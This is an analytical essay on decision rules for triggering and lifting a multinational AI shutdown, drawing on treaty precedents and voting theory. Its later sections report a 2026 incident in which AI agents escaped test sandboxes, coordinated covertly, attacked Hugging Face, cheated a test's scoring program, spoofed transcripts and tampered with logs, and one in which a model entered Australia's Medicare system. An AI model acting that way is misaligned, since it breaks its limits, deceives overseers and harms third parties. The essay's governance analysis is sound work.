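Diplomats call a decision rule "positive consensus" if a measure takes effect only when all parties agree to it, and "reverse consensus" if it takes effect unless all parties agree to reject it. With five parties, a halt therefore needs the support of all five under positive consensus (a 5-of-5 trigger) but only one under reverse consensus (a 1-of-5 trigger).

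If an election crisis kept a government from voting, its missing vote would help keep AI running under positive consensus, where a shutdown needs every party's agreement. Under reverse consensus, where a shutdown goes ahead unless every party agrees to block it, the missing vote would help stop AI.

The two defaults also differ in how often states must decide. States might vote on a shutdown only after something alarming had happened, but chips with monthly licences would need approval twelve times a year. If all five states must sign each renewal, and each wrongly sees a danger 5% of the time, each month carries a 23% chance of a false stop. Over a year, the five states make sixty separate judgements, so the chance of at least one false stop is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

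If four signatures are enough, the chance of a false stop in a year drops to 24%, and with three it is 1.4%. These figures are too high if a state tends to repeat its mistakes from month to month, because the errors then cluster. They are too low if a state always refuses to sign in order to hurt its rivals. One such state would raise the chance to 91% under the four-signature rule and 16% under the three-signature rule.

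### Why unanimity can fail to protect the innocent

This section has so far assumed that a state that sees no danger votes against a shutdown. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that voters may have good reason to vote against their own evidence, even when they all want the right result. They studied juries, where most people assume that requiring a unanimous verdict protects innocent defendants.

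A juror's vote changes a unanimous verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt can therefore reason that, in the only case where the vote matters, eleven other people have seen signs of guilt. Deciding that the others are probably right, the juror votes to convict. If several jurors reason this way, they can convict someone whom most of them privately believed innocent. But a single juror who sticks to a mistaken doubt can still free someone who is guilty.

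A key holder could make the same calculation. Suppose again that one case in a hundred is a real danger, and take a state that has seen nothing wrong:

1. Its vote matters only if the other four states vote to stop.
2. A state is sixteen times as likely to see a danger when one exists (0.8 ÷ 0.05). Four honest votes to stop therefore make a real danger 16^4, or 65,536, times as likely compared with no danger.
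3. The state's own all-clear points the other way, but only by a factor of 4.75 (0.95 ÷ 0.2).
4. Starting from odds of 99 to 1 against a real danger, the state ends up with odds of about 139 to 1 in favour, so it votes to stop.

If every state did this, their votes would carry no information and the reasoning would no longer hold. In equilibrium, where no state can do better by changing its own behaviour, a state that has seen no sign of danger still votes to stop 13% of the time if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The five states then stop 39% of real dangers, slightly more than honest voters would, but false alarms become more than 500 times as common, at about 18 per 100,000 harmless cases. If only four of the five votes were needed, equally strategic states would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, stopping 74% of real dangers with about 7 false alarms per 100,000 harmless cases.

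Peter Coughlan, then at Harvard University, replied that this model leaves out two features of real juries. Jurors can talk before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree does not acquit. In 49 US states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous both to convict and to acquit, and otherwise there is a mistrial (Povilonis, 2026, *Nonunanimous Aquittals*). A juror who votes to convict despite private doubts might therefore cause a mistrial when everyone else votes to acquit. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) found that with either feature, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

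Experiments also give unanimity some support. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) found that experimental juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports that people behaved significantly differently when they voted one after another instead of all at once, so a treaty should probably specify whether key holders vote in sequence or simultaneously.

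Coughlan's defence of unanimity applies only partly to a joint shutdown. If a vote to stop fails, the AI keeps running, just as if the states had unanimously found it harmless. There is no equivalent of a mistrial unless the treaty creates one, such as a short pause while investigators gather more evidence for a second vote. States can discuss the decision, but they keep secrets from one another and want different outcomes, so they have less reason than jurors to believe what they hear. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

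### Who must agree to restart

Once AI activity has stopped, the states can err by restarting it while the danger remains or by keeping it stopped after the danger has gone.

Suppose the same five states vote every month on whether to restart, with the same error rates as before. Each state has a 0.2 probability of missing a danger that remains and a 0.05 probability of seeing a danger when it has gone.

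| Votes needed to restart | Danger remains: chance of restarting within a year | Danger gone: chance of restarting at the first vote | Danger gone, but one state always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.4% | 77% | Never |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 98% | 81% |
| 3 of 5 | 51% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 2 of 5 | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A simple majority works well for deciding to stop but poorly for deciding every month whether to restart. Each vote is another chance to overlook the danger, and one mistake would end the halt. Voting less often greatly reduces this risk. With two votes a year, the 3-of-5 rule would wrongly end the halt 11% of the time.

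Requiring unanimity to restart AI development is the safest rule if every state is honest, but a single dishonest state makes it the worst. If two states can stop all AI development and all five must agree to resume it, a halt caused by a false alarm could last many years because one government benefits from it. That government could also demand concessions in return for its consent. Other governments would foresee this and might hesitate to vote for even a short stop, so a trigger that requires only two votes could become hard to use. Someone who wants AI development to stay stopped until every doubter is satisfied might still accept these drawbacks.

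The reverse arrangement, in which all five parties must agree to stop and any one may restart, makes a halt fragile because it lasts only as long as all five remain convinced. Even if the danger is real, there is a 67% chance that at least one party would change its mind at the first monthly vote.

A halt that expires unless the states renew it can be fragile. If renewal takes four votes out of five, any two states can end the halt by not voting to renew it. The thirty-day emergency changes in the MIRI agreement have the same weakness.

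If three votes stop AI development and three votes restart it, a single state that keeps changing its mind can repeatedly halt and restart the whole industry. Requiring four votes to restart would prevent this, although any two states could then prolong the halt. A treaty could also lower the restart threshold over time, say from five votes in the first year to four in the second. A state that was only bargaining could then no longer block a restart alone, but neither could a state with a well-founded fear that the others did not share.

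### Short stops by a few, long ones by many

The number of states that must agree can also depend on how long the stop lasts. For example, any two of the five states could stop a dangerous activity for fourteen days, but four would have to agree to keep it stopped after that.

The short stop gives states time to investigate. Suppose that after two weeks of sharing evidence, each state recognises a real danger with probability 0.95 instead of 0.8. The two-stage rule would then lead to a lasting halt in 97% of cases of real danger, compared with 74% if the states held only a 4-of-5 vote at the start. But it would also cause an unnecessary two-week stop in about one of every 44 harmless cases.

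If states learned nothing from the investigation, the two-stage rule would do no better than the single vote, because a shutdown would need two successful votes instead of one. One state that always refused would also reduce the 97% to 79%, so the design only partly solves the problem of states protecting their own laboratories.

The treaty would have to prevent the same two states from calling a new short stop each time one expired, or they could maintain a halt for years by themselves. It could require new evidence each time, or limit how many short stops a state may support in a year. States might be more willing to risk being outvoted if later votes could not change these limits. Aarne and Petrie consider building similar limits on future rules into the chips, but think this would be technically difficult, partly because it is hard to define precisely when a rule unfairly favours one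 state.

Another possibility is to require more votes for more disruptive measures. For instance, two states could freeze a large training run, but it would take four to shut down models that hospitals and businesses were using. This follows Buchanan and Tullock's advice that a group should come closer to unanimity when a decision could seriously harm a member. But shutting down a model that is already attacking computer networks would also take four votes, and that is when states have the least time to collect them. Limiting how long the shutdown lasts would suit that case better than limiting what it covers.

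Small groups have fewer rules to choose from. Aarne and Petrie note that if there are only three blocs, any two form a majority and can coerce the third. With two key holders, as in the MIRI agreement, either one can order a stop alone or both must agree. If each detects danger as accurately as before, letting either one order a stop would catch 96% of real dangers but cause false alarms in 10% of harmless cases, while requiring both would catch only 64% of real dangers. The two countries could combine the rules by letting either one order a two-week stop and requiring both to extend it.

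## Collective triggers in existing treaties

Existing treaties already contain most of the voting rules described above. Some let one state start a drastic measure, while others require dozens of votes. Few of these rules have been used much, but their record gives some idea of how key holders behave.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up if the world accepted joint control. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made the offer in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and license the rest.

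Baruch listed five offences, including running a dangerous project without a licence, and wanted swift and certain punishment for each. Any of the five great powers could use its veto to protect itself or a friend, so Baruch wanted to remove the veto for nuclear violations only. He thought a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving too little time for a long debate.

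He did not say what voting rule would replace the veto. A news report from the time, in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, describes a plan under which the Authority would report serious violations to the treaty's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. A grave violation might also justify self-defence. In practice, enforcement might have fallen to whichever states were willing to fight.

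On the day of the speech, delegates were already calling the veto clause "unrealistic" in private, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The order of disarmament was just as divisive. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, and only as international control took effect. Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, reported that the Soviets proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. Neither side changed its position in six months. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union was unwilling to surrender its veto and abstained when the commission voted on 31 December 1946, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

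A better voting clause might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Still, the dispute over whether inspections or disarmament should come first could easily recur with AI. A country that is behind has little reason to accept inspectors while the leader keeps its best models, and the leader has little reason to give up those models before inspections work.

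Baruch proposed that only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants. This would make a trigger simpler, because anyone else found running one would be breaking the rules, and nobody would have to work out what the plant was for. The AI treaty proposals that reserve large training runs for a joint laboratory would have the same advantage.

### The Security Council

The Security Council's veto, which the Baruch Plan left in place, comes from Article 27(3) of the UN Charter. The article requires nine votes for a substantive decision, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice the Council does not count an abstention as a veto, so a permanent member can let a measure pass without supporting it. The Charter sets no deadline for a decision.

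The UN Security Council can act fast. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Council voted 14 to 0 that day to demand its withdrawal, with Yemen not taking part. Four days later it imposed a near-total trade embargo, and in November it authorised force, with China abstaining. The invasion was impossible to dispute, and no permanent member was willing to use its veto to protect Iraq.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the UN Security Council voted the next day on a draft that deplored the invasion and demanded a withdrawal. Eleven members voted for it, two more than the required nine, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Russia voted against, which was enough to defeat it. On 2 March the General Assembly passed a similar text by 141 votes to 5, but the Assembly could only recommend that Russia leave.

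Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Security Council is voting on peaceful settlement. An accused state on the Council may still vote on binding measures against it, such as sanctions.

The Council took a day to vote in both crises, so it did not fail to act in 2022 because it was slow. If it held the trigger for an AI shutdown, it could probably act quickly against a developer in a country without a veto or an ally willing to use one on its behalf. It could not act against a laboratory in the United States or China unless that country's government agreed or abstained. Abstaining might be useful because a government could allow a shutdown without having to tell its own industry that it had voted for one.

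### Sending inspectors unless most states object

Two arms-control treaties let states send inspectors into a country that may be cheating, but with opposite defaults. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. The convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* requires three quarters of all Council members, or 31 votes, to stop an inspection, and only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

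Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state it accuses may vote on whether to block it. If both are on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must object to stop the inspection. A government that doesn't respond in time is not counted as objecting, which makes the inspection more likely to go ahead.

To discourage false alarms, the convention has the Council consider, after the inspectors report, whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, the Council may ask it to pay some of the cost. The accused state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it cannot refuse the inspection.

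On paper, the challenge inspection is the strongest trigger in arms control. No member had requested one by July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members are also behind on preparations. Of the 193, 51 had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not told the organisation which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

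There were many suspected violations. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, cites research that documented at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war. One of them, at Douma on 7 April 2018, killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

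His own account of one of those sites, the Barzah research centre near Damascus, gives reason to doubt that an inspection would have settled much. The OPCW was already inspecting Barzah under a separate decision. In January 2017 it gave Syria ten days' notice of the first visit, but Syria postponed the visit on security grounds, and the inspectors arrived more than five weeks after the notice. They did not see every area. The two inspections before the air strikes found nothing wrong, either because there was nothing to find or because Barzah's managers had had time to clear the site.

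Although this trigger has gone unused, states have asked the OPCW for less confrontational missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere, on terms agreed case by case. But the organisation's staff cannot begin an investigation themselves, as its head reminded members in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). A government has to make the accusation, and it may prefer not to for fear of revealing its intelligence sources or inviting an inspection in return. A 1-of-n trigger for AI could go unused for the same reasons. The calculations in the previous section assume that a state votes to stop whenever it sees a danger, so they may make such a rule look better than it is.

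### Sending inspectors only if enough states agree

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, puts the burden on the states that want an inspection. The treaty text in Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) sets out the procedure:

1. A state asks for an inspection, using data from the treaty's monitoring stations, its own technical intelligence, or both.
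2. The Director-General passes the request to the accused state within 6 hours and asks for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours.
3. The Executive Council decides within 96 hours of the request. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour.
4. If they do, the inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request.

If 15 members of each treaty's council want an inspection and all the others vote against it, the chemical inspection goes ahead, because only 26 members have objected and it takes 31 to stop it. The nuclear inspection does not go ahead, because it needs 30 votes in favor.

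Once nuclear inspectors are in the country, the default changes to continuing. They report within 25 days, and the inspection then goes on unless 26 of the Council's 51 members vote within 72 hours to end it. Drilling for samples needs 26 votes in favour. If the inspectors recommend stopping early, the inspection ends unless two thirds of the Council objects. A treaty can therefore use different thresholds for starting, continuing and ending one measure, and an AI treaty could likewise set different thresholds for a short stop and a long halt. The penalties for abusive requests are also heavier than under the chemical convention, since the Council can suspend a state's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council.

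None of this has ever operated, because the treaty is not in force. According to CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for it, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified by July 2026. But the treaty cannot take effect until all 44 named states with nuclear technology ratify it, and nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, citing the US failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

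Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 30 of the 51 Executive Council members can approve an on-site inspection. They cannot use this power yet because the treaty takes effect only when all 44 countries on a fixed list have ratified it. An AI treaty could be delayed in the same way if it waited for every country with a chip industry to join. It could avoid the delay by starting without the holdouts, but the halt would not cover them. For the test ban, the holdouts include the three countries with the most nuclear weapons.

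The treaty is not in force, but more than 90% of the 337 planned facilities in its monitoring network are running, and they detected all of North Korea's declared tests. CTBTO counts only ten occasions since 1996 on which any country has held nuclear tests, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. States can evidently build and share a system for gathering evidence before they agree on how to act on it.

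### Trade rulings that take effect by default

The World Trade Organization (WTO) adopts dispute rulings by reverse consensus. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of experts rules on the complaint, and the membership adopts the ruling within 60 days unless every member agrees to reject it or a party appeals. Members adopt appeal rulings the same way within 30 days. Adoption is practically automatic because the winner would have to agree to reject the ruling. Before 1995, adoption required consensus, so the loser could block it.

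However, members chose the appeal judges by positive consensus. The Appellate Body had seven seats, and three judges heard each case. The United States complained that the judges had exceeded their powers, and in 2017 it began blocking all new appointments. By 11 December 2019, the terms of two of the last three judges had expired, leaving too few to hear new appeals. From then on, a government that lost a case could keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that the body could not hear.

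The European Union, China and other members of the World Trade Organization set up a substitute appeal system in 2020. It works for the governments that joined, but the United States did not join.

The United States blocked the appointment of judges at the World Trade Organization because that required only one member's objection, whereas blocking a ruling required every member's agreement. An AI treaty might have the same weakness even if its shutdown rule were very hard to block. A state that disliked the rule could refuse to approve a budget, a Director-General or the experts who certify the evidence. Letting officials stay in office until they are replaced and funding the technical body several years ahead would help.

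### Snapback

The "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran is the clearest recent example of a collective measure that one state could set off. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and all fifteen members of the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231*. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions without a Russian or Chinese veto, so the resolution had the Council vote on whether to continue the relief rather than whether to restore the sanctions.

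According to the full text in the United Nations record, any state in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Security Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Without such a resolution, the old sanctions came back at midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day. A veto could therefore restore the sanctions but not prevent them from returning. The state that gave notice could call off the process within the 30 days if Iran resolved the problem, which left time to bargain.

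France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions relief, which South Korea had submitted as Council president. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, reports that only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan supported it, five votes short of the nine it needed. Nine members voted against. A week later Russia and China tried to extend the deal and its relief by six months but lost by the same count, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned on schedule at midnight on 27 September.

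Russia and China refused to recognise this. They argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure, so their notice had no legal effect. They held that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption, and that the sanctions expired with it. China's refusal matters a good deal because the country is the main buyer of Iran's oil. A rule can prevent states from vetoing a trigger, but a powerful state that considers the trigger invalid can still decline to carry out the result.

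The resolution was also unclear about who could give notice. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to use snapback in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected that argument, and the attempt failed. A shutdown treaty would need to say whether a state that has left the treaty, or has broken its rules, can still take part in triggering a shutdown.

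The expiry date seems to have influenced when the Europeans gave notice, which was about seven weeks before the power to restore sanctions would have lapsed. Key holders under an AI treaty with a fixed end date might likewise be tempted to order a halt on doubtful evidence while they still could. Using a collective trigger can also lead the target to stop keeping its side of the deal. Resolution 2231 records Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds for doing so. A country subjected to an AI halt might similarly decide it was free to resume training in secret.

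### Two governments, two keys

All these rules depend on states obeying a decision, but between 1959 and 1963 Britain and the United States had joint physical control of a weapon. British crews operated sixty American-made Thor nuclear missiles at bases in eastern England, while the warheads stayed in American custody. A British officer and an American officer each had to turn a key to launch a missile, and a 1958 agreement required the two governments to make the decision jointly. Nobody ever fired one of these missiles with a warhead. The crews could launch within about 15 minutes, so joint control can be fast if the governments have already decided.

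This 2-of-2 rule protected both countries against an unwanted launch, because a missile does nothing until somebody launches it. An AI system that is already running continues until somebody stops it, so if a shutdown button needed two keys, either government could keep the system running by withholding its key. The closer equivalent is a chip that needs licences from two governments.

The controls on Thor were also easier to enforce than controls on AI chips would be. The two countries were allies, the weapons stood at a few known bases, and American personnel were stationed beside the warheads. Britain could in theory have seized a warhead, but it would have lost its most important ally. A government that bypassed the controls on its own AI chips might have less to lose.

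### What the rules have in common, and where AI differs

The table shows the smallest group that could start each measure and the smallest that could block it.

| Arrangement | Who can start it | Who can block it | Time limit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No voting rule specified | No veto for violators | Punishment as immediate as possible | Never took effect |
| Security Council | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | 1 permanent member, or any 7 members | None | Acted on Iraq in 1990; blocked on Ukraine in 2022 |
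| Chemical challenge inspection | 1 state | 31 of 41 | 12 hours to block | No request by July 2025 |
| Test-ban inspection | 30 of 51 | 22 of 51 | 96 hours to decide | Treaty not in force |
| WTO appeal ruling | The winning state | All members together | 30 days | No new appeals heard since December 2019 |
| Iran snapback | 1 participant, if the Council does not vote to keep the relief | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | 30 days | Used in 2025; Russia and China reject the result |
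| Thor missiles | Both governments | Either government | About 15 minutes to launch | Never launched in war |

The shortest deadline for a vote in these treaties is 12 hours, and that vote only decides whether inspectors may travel. Triggers led to drastic measures in two cases, the Security Council's action against Iraq and the return of sanctions on Iran, and neither country had a veto. An AI halt, by contrast, would fall most heavily on the countries that would have to vote for it.

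In the 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, one of the MIRI researchers behind the treaty drafts, lists other differences, including that governments own nuclear weapons while private companies develop AI. This is a complication, but inspectors already visit privately owned factories under the chemical convention.

A harder problem is that a more capable AI model is both more useful and more dangerous, whereas a reactor and a bomb are different objects. The money at stake is also much greater. Scher compares the market for ozone-destroying chemicals, worth about $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out in 1987, with the $4 trillion value of Nvidia alone in 2025. Yearly sales and a company's share value are different measures, so he cautiously estimates the difference at about thirty-fold.

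Governments also disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Test-ban inspectors would only have to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place, but states that shut down an AI system before it caused harm would be acting on a forecast. The snapback rule also depended on a judgement, that Iran's non-performance was "significant", and Russia and China disputed the whole procedure. States would have less to dispute if the trigger were tied to a limit on training compute.

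One of the differences Scher identifies would make agreement easier. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence that nobody could control would also threaten the country that built it. Few governments seem to believe this yet, but any that did would have a selfish reason to stop its own laboratories, which no government had in 1946.

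## The evidence for a shutdown and the time it takes

Key holders need evidence before they can vote, and in 2026 evidence of AI incidents was slow to emerge. The treaty councils described above mostly work to deadlines of hours or days. But OpenAI realised only a week after the Hugging Face break-in ended that its agents were responsible, and the Australian government learned only after 84 days that an AI model had entered part of its Medicare system.

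### Three kinds of evidence

States could vote on a measurement, on an incident that has already happened, or on a judgement that danger is coming.

Training compute is the easiest measurement for a rival to check. The developer and the data-centre operator know the true figure, and inspectors or signed records from the chips could confirm it. Anyone cheating would have to use unregistered chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that other countries might settle for checking that every publicly available model matches a recorded training run, because companies are unlikely to spend heavily on a model they cannot release.

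The Hugging Face attack weakens that suggestion because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. It was also similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model that took part, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A compute limit that allowed one model would probably have allowed the other.

A capability test measures something closer to the danger, but the developer usually runs it and can hide a worrying result or submit a weaker version of the model. A score can be wrong even when the developer is honest. The agents in the July incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they found a universal way to cheat, then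 spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. A rival could check a score by running the test itself, if the developer gave it access to the model. Or a few flexHEG devices could run the test and sign the result, which would take far less special hardware than recording a whole training run.

The victim of an incident may be the first to notice it. Other states can examine the victim's computers and confirm the damage, but only the developer's records can show whether an AI system acted on its own. The developer might hide those records. A government could also blame a runaway AI for an attack by its own hackers.

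Judgements of coming danger are the hardest to check, because nobody can confirm a forecast until the danger has either arrived or failed to. A rival government can examine the evidence behind the forecast, but the government making it can choose which evidence to share. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the people who investigated the July attack called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. OpenAI described the same behaviour as an unintended by-product of models trying to solve a test. Both descriptions could be accurate, and a council would still have to decide whether the next model was likely to do something worse.

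### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its hacking tests in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from the internet, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The agents could still reach Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software. In May some agents began leaving notes for one another there, and the notes grew into a message board. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) is the source for the 16 July announcement.

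| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a council of states could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time an OpenAI team notices disallowed access | Nothing, unless OpenAI reported it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue | Nothing, unless OpenAI reported it |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of Artifactory, shuts it down, makes repairs and resumes testing | Nothing, unless OpenAI reported it |
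| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw | Nothing; OpenAI had not noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | At most, what Hugging Face had found |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by autonomous AI agents | An attack with no known operator |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents, begins containing them and tells the public the next day | The company's admission |
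| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | Two detailed accounts, one partly independent |

The earliest a council could have voted was 16 July. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. An order to stop might still have helped, since in Willison's timeline the agents kept attacking OpenAI's systems until 19 July. But the source was still unknown, so the states could have been sure of stopping these agents only by stopping every developer's agents.

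OpenAI did not know the source either. On 16 July it asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July it detected suspicious activity on its own systems, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords it had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were the same.

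From 21 July the council could have named the right company, but OpenAI had already begun to contain the agents. The council would still have had to decide whether to impose a longer halt, for example on training similar models or testing them with the safeguards off. It could have taken more time over that decision and would have wanted better evidence than OpenAI's own account.

The outside evidence arrived 36 days later. OpenAI had invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 had joined the attack. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that 7%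 of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so an investigator cannot trust a log of what an agent did without checking it.

The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a longer period, from 26 June, but neither period includes May, when the behaviour began. OpenAI could also redact the report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says so.

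One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* objected to the investigation's restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have. A Chinese official would have even more reason to object, because American researchers investigated an American company on terms the company set.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Australian government heard about the intrusion on 10 September.

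A council could therefore not have voted before 10 September, and could have voted then only if Australia had passed on the news. Its evidence would have been OpenAI's account of an incident twelve weeks earlier. Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its own servers, but the Australian authorities apparently depended on OpenAI to tell them.

If OpenAI had noticed the Medicare intrusion and reported it the day it happened, governments would have known 23 days before the Hugging Face break-in that one of OpenAI's models was entering other people's computers.

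### Where the time goes

In July, ten days passed between the start of the break-in and OpenAI's public admission. If a council had been ready to act, under the 96-hour limit in the nuclear test-ban treaty, a decision about the right company would have come up to 14 days after the break-in began. In the Medicare case, it would have taken up to 88 days. Shortening the limit from 96 hours to 12 would have cut the total by a quarter in the first case and by 4% in the second.

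The July figure also understates the delay, because it counts from the break-in. Evidence took 56 days to become public if we count from 26 May, when agents reached the internet and an OpenAI team noticed something similar.

### When a warning looks like a trick

Even a prompt warning may not persuade a rival. If an American laboratory announced that its newest model had tried to deceive its developers, Chinese officials might suspect that Washington wanted them to slow down while American companies caught up or pulled further ahead. Aarne and Petrie warn that other states could see such an unverifiable claim as an attempt to make them too cautious.

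Some people in China already read American concern this way. Asia Times (2026) reports that when the two governments planned talks on AI this summer, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. China's government also argues that countries should not use AI safety as a pretext for technological barriers.

A warning is weaker evidence of danger when the government sending it is more likely to send false ones. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that one case in a hundred is a real danger, and that a government warns its rival in 80% of those cases. If it also sends false warnings in 20% of the harmless cases to gain time, a warning raises the probability of real danger from 1% to only about 4%. If convincing false warnings were hard to produce, and the government could send one in only 1% of harmless cases, a warning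 would raise the probability to about 45%.

Aarne and Petrie's answer is to make the claims verifiable. If a data centre's flexHEG devices routinely produced signed records of nearly all its work, the developer could use them after an incident to prove what had happened, in roughly these steps:

1. The developer shows which model was running and when, with signatures that other states can check.
2. The records account for nearly all of the centre's significant computing, so that the developer cannot leave out the inconvenient parts.
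3. The developer proves particular facts, such as which safety tests the model took and how it scored, without handing over the weights or the training data.
4. If the records leave doubts, foreign experts question the model themselves and see whether the behaviour recurs.

Governments would have to keep the records routinely, because a government that began only after an alarm could choose what to record. Records made outside the agents' reach would also have been useful in July, when agents were trying to tamper with the logs.

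Signed records could prove that a model had misbehaved, but perhaps not that the misbehaviour was a cause for concern. A government could deliberately train a model to misbehave and present genuine records of the result, so a suspicious rival would also want to know how the model had been trained. The records do not cover data centres without the devices, where the government giving the warning might be continuing the work it wants others to stop. Some evidence is also dangerous to share. A full record of the Hugging Face attack would contain working instructions for exploiting security flaws, which a state would hesitate to give to a rival.

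Stopping its own work first might make a government's warning more believable, since a trick would then cost it something.

### The US–China incident channel

The two countries with the most advanced AI now have an agreement to warn each other. In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York, where American officials proposed a way of reporting AI incidents that affect national security. The teams discussed AI as part of their trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Each side may therefore be more inclined to see a warning as a bargaining move.

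The governments reached the agreement later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. They announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred term for AI, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

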